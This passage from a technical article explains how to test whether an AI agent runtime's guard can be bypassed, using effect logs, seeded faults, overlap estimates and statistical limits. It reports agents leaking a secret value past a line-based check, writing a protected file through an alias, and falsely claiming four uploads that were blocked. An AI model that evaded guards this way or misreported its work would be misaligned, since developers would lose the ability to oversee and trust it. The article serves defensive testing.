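The sandbox stopped all observed harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator allowed the uploads again, but it also let through some of the leaks. In the runs that leaked, the guard ran on every one of these requests but checked where the request was going, not what it contained. The text check in the last row refused any request that contained a complete line from the secret file, but in two runs the agent sent only the secret value, without the rest of its line.

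In a separate test, an agent wrote to a protected file through an alias, a second name for the same file. The guard compared names and let the write through, but the sandbox blocked it because its restriction applied to the file itself.

The observer also exposed false claims by the agent. In four runs, a stricter content check blocked an upload and the server received nothing, but the agent said it had published the report. A tester who relied on the agent's account would have recorded four uploads that never happened.

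The observer also missed the secret in three requests that carried it in encoded form. In the two main sets of runs, it could not detect deleted files or files that the agent changed and then restored. The study used one model and tasks that the researchers wrote, so the counts compare configurations on those tasks and do not predict how often attacks succeed elsewhere.

### Matching effects to decisions

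Singh and Srinivasa used the observer to count harmful effects. A developer can use the same kind of record to look for unguarded paths, by asking whether the guard approved each effect beforehand. This also exposes harmless effects that no guard approved, which matter because an attacker could use the same path. Let *E* be the observed effects and *A* the guard's "allow" decisions. The suspicious effects are

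> *U* = {*e* ∈ *E* : no earlier decision in *A* covers *e*}.

A decision covers an effect if it approved that operation on that object with those arguments. Suppose that an agent resumes a saved task at 09:00 and the guard records three decisions:

| Time | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | Write `summary.txt` | Allow |
| 09:00:09 | Run the test suite | Allow |
| 09:00:31 | Delete `old.csv` | Deny |

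This log looks perfectly healthy. An observer outside the runtime records four effects:

| Time | Effect | Decision that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:01 | Mail server accepted a message to Bob | None |
| 09:00:05 | `summary.txt` changed | 09:00:04 |
| 09:00:10 | Test program started | 09:00:09 |
| 09:00:12 | Test program wrote a temporary file | 09:00:09 |

The deletion had no effect, so the runtime enforced the denial. The message to Bob has no matching decision in the guard's log and went out just after the task resumed, so the resume routine is the first place to look. If the log had contained a denial for that message, the likely fault would be a runtime that fails to enforce denials, as happened with subagents in Cursor.

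A broad approval can hide an unguarded effect. If a poisoned test deletes a file, the deletion appears to match the approval to run the test suite. The developer can reduce this problem by listing the effects each tool should have, or by using a guard that decides whether to allow each system call. The runtime also has effects, such as writing logs and contacting the model, and the developer has to exempt them as carefully as the CQUAL team's "safe" functions.

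The record of effects must come from a source other than the guard. For example, the audit counters in *Governed MCP* increase only when a call reaches the gateway. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a more suitable source, a kernel-level log of the commands, files and hosts that an agent and its subprocesses use.

*DFAH-Bench* (2026) reports a small test of how well a second record exposes omissions. Its team deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs by financial agents. Comparing these with a second record, made as each tool finished, exposed all 48 deletions, while checking only whether the required tools appeared exposed 24. However, both records came from the same process, so a tool call that bypassed the recording code could be missing from both. Watson's study gives another reason to use an independent record, because in some of those systems a program could cause the log to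 show different arguments from the ones the kernel used.

Matching is a form of dynamic analysis, so it exposes the faulty resume routine in the example only because someone resumed a task while a message was still waiting.

When a tool affects another machine, the second record can come from the service that carried out the action. For example, the developer can find the refund for order 4471 in the payment service's records, then search the guard's log for its approval. This works even if the tool ran on a provider's server, as long as both records include the same order or transaction number.

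## Measuring what an analysis misses and assembling the evidence

A graph search, a type checker or a comparison of effects with decisions can find no problems while an unguarded path remains. How much such a result is worth depends on how often the method misses a real path. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because it would take a complete list of the real flaws. A developer can estimate it by planting faults on purpose, by comparing what two tools find, or by counting test runs without a bypass, but all three estimates can be far too low.

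### Seeded faults

Suppose an agent runtime calls its guard in 50 places. The developer deletes one of these calls, runs the analysis tool on the altered program, restores the call, and does the same for each of the others. If the tool flags 45 of the 50 altered versions, its estimated recall is 90%.

Fifty trials leave considerable uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit an observed rate *p* in *n* trials:

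> (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the range is about 79% to 96%. Even 50 out of 50 would give a lower limit of 93%.

The developer can now calculate how much a clean report lowers the chance that the runtime has one unguarded path. If that chance was 50% before the analysis, a clean report from a tool with 90% recall lowers it to about 9%. At the low and high ends of the recall interval, it falls to 17% and 4%.

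This calculation assumes that real omissions resemble deleted calls, which may not be true. A deletion removes a check that a programmer knew was needed, whereas the resume routine never had a check because its author did not think it needed one. Deletions can also overstate how much a tool like PeX catches, because PeX infers its rules from the surrounding code and can still infer the rule from the checks that remain after one deletion. A function that nobody ever guarded has no check to delete, so the trial leaves out the cases that PeX is certain to miss.

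According to *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024), earlier research found that analyzers miss most real defects because no rule targets them or because the defects are specific to one kind of program. A developer who plants only faults covered by the tool's rules will not discover that it misses these defects.

A runtime with a single guard in front of a single executor may have only one guard call to delete, so it makes more sense to add bypasses, for example by having the resume routine, a plugin installer or a scheduled job call the executor directly. The developer can also undo past fixes one at a time, which restores omissions that really happened, but only those that somebody found.

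### What published seeding experiments found

The experiment closest to deleting guard calls tested a different kind of program. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, examined a verifier that accepts or refuses published test results after comparing them with the files behind them. Hill disabled its refusal statements one at a time and counted how often the existing tests noticed:

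| Stage | Disabled refusals that the tests caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37 of 112 | 33% |
| After fixing four known flaws, with a test case for each | 39 of 119 | 33% |
| After writing a test for each refusal missed at the start | 112 of 119 | 94% |

The four fixes added seven refusals, and the tests caught the removal of only two. They caught no more removals among the original 112 refusals than before. A developer who fixes a reported bypass and adds a test for it therefore learns little about the other routes. Hill acknowledges that the rise to 94% is partly due to how the new tests were chosen, since each was written to fail when its refusal is removed.

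Hill had also found the four flaws by hand. Three involved refusals that the tests had failed to protect. The fourth existed because nobody had written the necessary refusal, so deleting existing refusals could not have revealed it. Hill cites a study by Just and colleagues of 357 real faults in five programs, in which 17% of the faults had no counterpart among the seeded ones. Those were general programming faults, so the share could be quite different for missing guard calls.

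The first measurement after the four fixes gave a false score of 119 out of 119. Two tests were already failing before Hill disabled anything, and the script counted every failure as a catch. The unaltered program therefore has to pass all the tests before the measurement starts. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the requirement that each planted fault come with the reason the system should reject it, so that an unrelated error does not count as a detection.

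Other researchers plant faults in the policy. In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, Martin and Xie made 906 faulty versions of 11 policies, for example by changing "permit" to "deny" in a rule. Three sets of test requests caught on average 47%, 38% and 59% of the faulty versions. The best set ran almost 99% of the rules, so running a rule is not enough to show that it is right. Masood, Bhatti and colleagues (2009) also warn, in *Scalable and Effective Test Generation for Role Based Access Control Systems*, that catching simple, single-change faults can give false confidence. Both papers are about wrong decisions by the policy. A test set could catch every fault of that kind even if the program sometimes fails to consult the policy.

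A tester can still find a missing guard by changing the policy and watching what the program does next. *Access Control Enforcement Testing*, by El Kateb, ElRakaiby and colleagues, applies this idea to a Java program for online meetings with 87 permission rules. Each rule is tested by running the same test twice, first with the permission and then with a prohibition in its place. If the program enforces the rule, the two records of method calls differ from the guard onward, and the second ends in a denial. Identical records suggest that the guard is missing or that the program consults it incorrectly. The paper gives no recall figure. An agent developer could easily copy the method by forbidding `send_email` and then trying every known route to it, including a resumed task.

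Seeding can also reveal why an analysis tool misses something. In *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques*, Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2021) planted private-data leaks in Android apps and studied the ones that leak detectors missed. They found 25 undocumented flaws in three detectors. One detector, FlowDroid, could not analyse fragments, app components used by more than 90% of the most popular apps. At least 13 research tools had used or extended FlowDroid, and none of their developers had mentioned the problem.

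These detectors look for leaks, not missing checks, but the same approach suits an agent runtime. A developer can plant the same bypass as a direct call, a decorated function, a registry lookup and a callback. A tool that flags only direct calls might score 90% on a test set made up mostly of them. Reporting results for each form is more useful than reporting the average because it shows which kinds of code need another method.

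An analysis can also miss a vulnerability because of a simple problem with the scan. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) examines 33 selected cases in which Semgrep, a code scanner, reported nothing, and finds that 14 contained a real vulnerability. In five of the 14, the scan did not include the files that developers later repaired. In another seven, it included those files but logged a problem, such as a file it could parse only in part. Developers should therefore read the tool's log before taking an empty report as evidence that the code has no vulnerabilities.

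### The overlap between two tools

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same arithmetic can estimate the number of flaws in a program. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of real flaws that two tools find, *m* the number that both find, and *N* the unknown total. If the tools are independent, the second should find the same share of the first tool's flaws as of all flaws, so *m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*. Rearranged, this gives

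> *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If one tool finds 14 flaws, the other finds 19, and 10 of those flaws are the same, the estimated total is about 27. Together the tools have found 23, so about four remain undetected.

PeX found 14 missing checks in Linux and ACHyb found 19, including all 14 of PeX's. The formula then gives

> *N* = 14 × 19 / 14 = 19,

which implies that the kernel had no hidden flaws. But whenever one tool's finds include all of the other's, *m* equals the smaller count and the formula returns the larger one. The result would have been 19 even if the kernel had contained a hundred missing checks. It is also known to be wrong, because the improved version of PeX later found a missing check in `base_sock_create` that neither tool had reported.

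The formula fails here because the tools are not independent. ACHyb follows PeX's steps, and both use existing checks to infer which functions are privileged. When Hu and colleagues compared the two, ACHyb's list of truly privileged functions contained all those on PeX's list, so PeX found none that ACHyb had missed.

The error can be large. Suppose a program has 40 unguarded paths, 20 through ordinary calls and 20 through callbacks that neither tool can follow. Each tool finds 18 of the first 20, and about 16 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 16, or about 20, so the developer concludes that hardly any are left when the 20 callback paths are still unguarded.

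Separate code does not make two tools independent. Ami and colleagues tested seven leak detectors for the 25 flaws and found each flaw in at least two detectors, including detectors that share no code. *SecDrift* (2026) describes a check of AI-generated programs in six categories where the scanners Bandit and Semgrep had both reported nothing. People read 15 programs from each category and found that 14 of the 15 in the cross-site scripting category were vulnerable. Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets attackers run code in another visitor's browser. The formula cannot give an estimate when neither tool finds anything, but reading 15 programs was enough to expose the problem.

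The overlap between two methods' findings is more informative when the methods rest on different assumptions, as with a graph search and a comparison of effects with the guard's decisions. If each method finds several paths around the guard but few of them are the same, many more probably remain undiscovered. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few remain, because both methods may rely on the same incomplete list of sensitive operations.

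### Test runs without a bypass

Suppose a developer runs the agent *n* times and an observer outside the runtime finds no effect without an approval. If the true chance of a bypass in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence:

> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the bypass rate is 0.3%. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 times a week would bypass its guard about 30 times.

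The limit applies only to the kinds of run the developer tested. In the faulty runtime, even a million ordinary turns would show no bypass, because it happens only when a task resumes with a call waiting. A random sample of real use might also miss it. If one run in 10,000 resumes with a waiting call, a sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including one. But an attacker who can edit the saved file can make a task resume with a waiting call every time.

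The developer should therefore count each route separately. If 300 resumptions, each with a tool call waiting, finish without a bypass, the bypass rate for the resumption route is probably at most about 1%. This estimate requires independent runs, and replaying one saved file 300 times is closer to a single test. One test of the right route is enough to find a fault that occurs every time, so large numbers of runs help mainly with faults that depend on timing, such as a guard that occasionally times out.

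An imperfect observer weakens the result further. If it detects only a share *d* of the bypasses, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*), so missing half of them doubles the limit. An observer that cannot detect a certain kind of effect, such as a deleted file, provides no limit for bypasses with that effect.

### A demonstration for the resumed run

None of these estimates can show that the runtime has no unguarded path. A developer can make a stronger case by designing the runtime so that few paths are possible, and then using analysis and tests to look for exceptions. For the small runtime with the faulty resume routine, this takes six steps:

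| Step | Claim it supports | Assumption left over |
|---|---|---|
| List the sensitive operations | The other steps look for the right effects | The list is complete |
| Reduce the routes to one executor | Only the executor can cause a listed effect | The types, credentials and sandbox leave no other way |
| Check dominance | Every path in the graph passes the guard's "allow" outcome | The graph contains every entry point and transition |
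| Seed faults | The checks detect the kinds of fault planted | Real faults resemble them |
| Match effects to decisions | The guard approved every effect recorded in the tests | The observer records every effect, and the tests take every route |
| Repeat at each release | The evidence applies to the current version | Users run the configuration that the developer tested |

**The list of sensitive operations** should name effects, such as writing files, deleting files, running programs and sending email, instead of tools. One tool can have several effects, like the batch tool whose undeclared deletion got past the guard that Shivakumar and colleagues built. A second person can build another list from the libraries the program imports, the passwords it holds and the system calls it makes, and compare it with the first. This step deserves the most care, because any operation missing from the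 list will also be missing from the later steps.

To reduce the routes to one executor, the developer sends resumed calls back to the dispatcher and makes the executor accept only a `CheckedCall`. The saved file stores the plain request, so the guard must check it again. Only the executor holds the mail password, and a sandbox stops other code from writing files or starting programs.

These restrictions matter because a runtime can control only the calls it receives. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a control layer between agents and outside services. It states that a caller with its own credentials for a service can bypass the layer, and it leaves whoever installs the layer to ensure that every call passes through it. In this runtime, the developer can test the restrictions by trying to send mail, write a file and start a program from code outside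 the executor.

To verify dominance, the developer runs the delete-and-search check on the fixed runtime. The gate is the guard's "allow" outcome, and the entry points are the model turn and the resume routine. The search should find no path to the executor. A second search, with the guard in place, confirms that the graph contains a path to the executor.

**Seed faults.** The developer puts the original fault back, along with others that would break the guarantee in different ways:

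| Planted fault | Check that should detect it |
|---|---|
| The resume routine sends a saved call straight to the executor | Compiler and graph search |
| The runtime logs a denial and runs the tool anyway | Test that forces a denial |
| The guard checks only the first of three calls in a response | Matching effects to decisions |
| A hook changes the email's recipient after approval | Matching effects to decisions |
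| A drafting step sends email over its own connection | Sandbox |
| The guard times out and the call goes ahead | Test that stops the guard |

The compiler should reject the first fault. To test whether the graph search would also catch it, the developer has to loosen the types temporarily. The developer should do the same for any other fault that an earlier protection blocks.

Six faults are too few to estimate a detection rate. Waghmare and Sufi disabled five protections in their control layer, one at a time, and ran 43 prepared test cases on each version. The tests detected all five changes, and four cases failed when the layer ignored denials. By the Wilson formula, detecting five out of five puts the lower limit on the detection rate at only 57%. They therefore present the result as a selected set of changes, not a measure of how thorough the tests are. A short list of faults is still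 useful because any fault that goes undetected reveals a check that does not work.

To match effects to decisions, the developer saves a task with an email waiting to be sent, resumes it, and compares the mail server's record with the guard's log. The policy should allow the email in one run and forbid it in another. Other runs should change the policy while the task is saved, edit the saved file, and stop the program at points where errors are likely.

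Waghmare and Sufi showed why the timing matters by stopping a process before an effect, after the effect but before the reply, or after the reply had reached the runtime but not the caller. They then restarted the process and counted the effects in a separate database. All 60 runs eventually reported success, but 25 had produced the same effect more than once, so a success message doesn't rule out a duplicate effect. Some of these runs deliberately used weak settings, so 25 out of 60 is not a failure rate.

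Each approval should therefore account for only one email. If the mail server records two messages and the guard's log has one approval, some code sent the second without calling the guard. If the log has two approvals, the guard ran both times, and the fault is that it allowed a repeat.

### Repeating the checks at each release

The evidence covers one version of the program, and the next change can add a path that bypasses the guard. Jaeger and colleagues raised this problem for Linux in 2002. They proposed that kernel developers rerun CQUAL and Vali whenever the kernel changed and look only at differences from the previous results. Specialists in the security hooks would investigate the cases that the developers could not resolve.

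The static checks would run as part of the normal build and add about ten minutes. Four kinds of change would still need a person to look at them, and each has a counterpart in an agent runtime:

| Change in the kernel | Counterpart in an agent runtime |
|---|---|
| A function classed as "safe" gains a sensitive operation | An exempt routine, such as logging, gains a new effect |
| Someone edits a function that has hand-written annotations | Someone edits code whose transitions the developer added to the graph by hand |
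| CQUAL reports an error for a new variable | The graph search reports a new unguarded path |
| CQUAL finds a new shortest path to a known error | A new route leads to an operation that the developer had exempted |

The changes in the top two rows are easy to miss because the tool may report no error. They undermine an assumption someone made by hand, so the analysis may no longer be sound.

Vali's part of the proposal compares its groups of operations from one version to the next. Its output leaves out line numbers, so moving a few lines does not produce a false difference. Adding an operation to an existing group or removing one is usually minor, but someone should review any operation that moves to another group or forms a new one. In an agent runtime, this comparison would show that a new version checks `send_email` under the policy for reading email, but a search for missing guard calls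 would not.

When Jaeger and colleagues made the proposal, they were still seeking permission to release the tools as open source, and some of the run-time testing was not yet automatic. It is unclear whether kernel developers ever adopted the checks, but PeX found missing LSM hooks in Linux 4.18.5, released in 2018.

In Hill's later measurements, the score fell from 100% to 97% after a new feature added 12 refusals, four of which the tests missed. The tests still caught everything they had caught before. Hill now has every build repeat the experiment and fail if the score drops below 99%.

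A change in what a percentage counts can also go undetected. Hill showed that moving four refusals into one shared function reduced the total from 146 to 143 without causing any test to fail. The verifier's build now compares the total with a recorded number and stops if they differ. An agent developer can do the same for entry points, sensitive operations and exemptions, so that nobody adds or removes one without updating the list.

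The analysis tools need retesting as well. Ami and colleagues' fix for the fragment problem went into FlowDroid in December 2017, but version 2.5 again failed to detect leaks in fragments. A developer who upgrades an analyzer should run it on the planted faults before trusting a clean report.

Between releases, an MCP server can add a tool in the middle of a conversation, and an administrator can switch off a hook in a settings file. Until someone repeats the checks, the runtime can block any tool that was not on the tested list and refuse to start if its settings differ from the tested ones.
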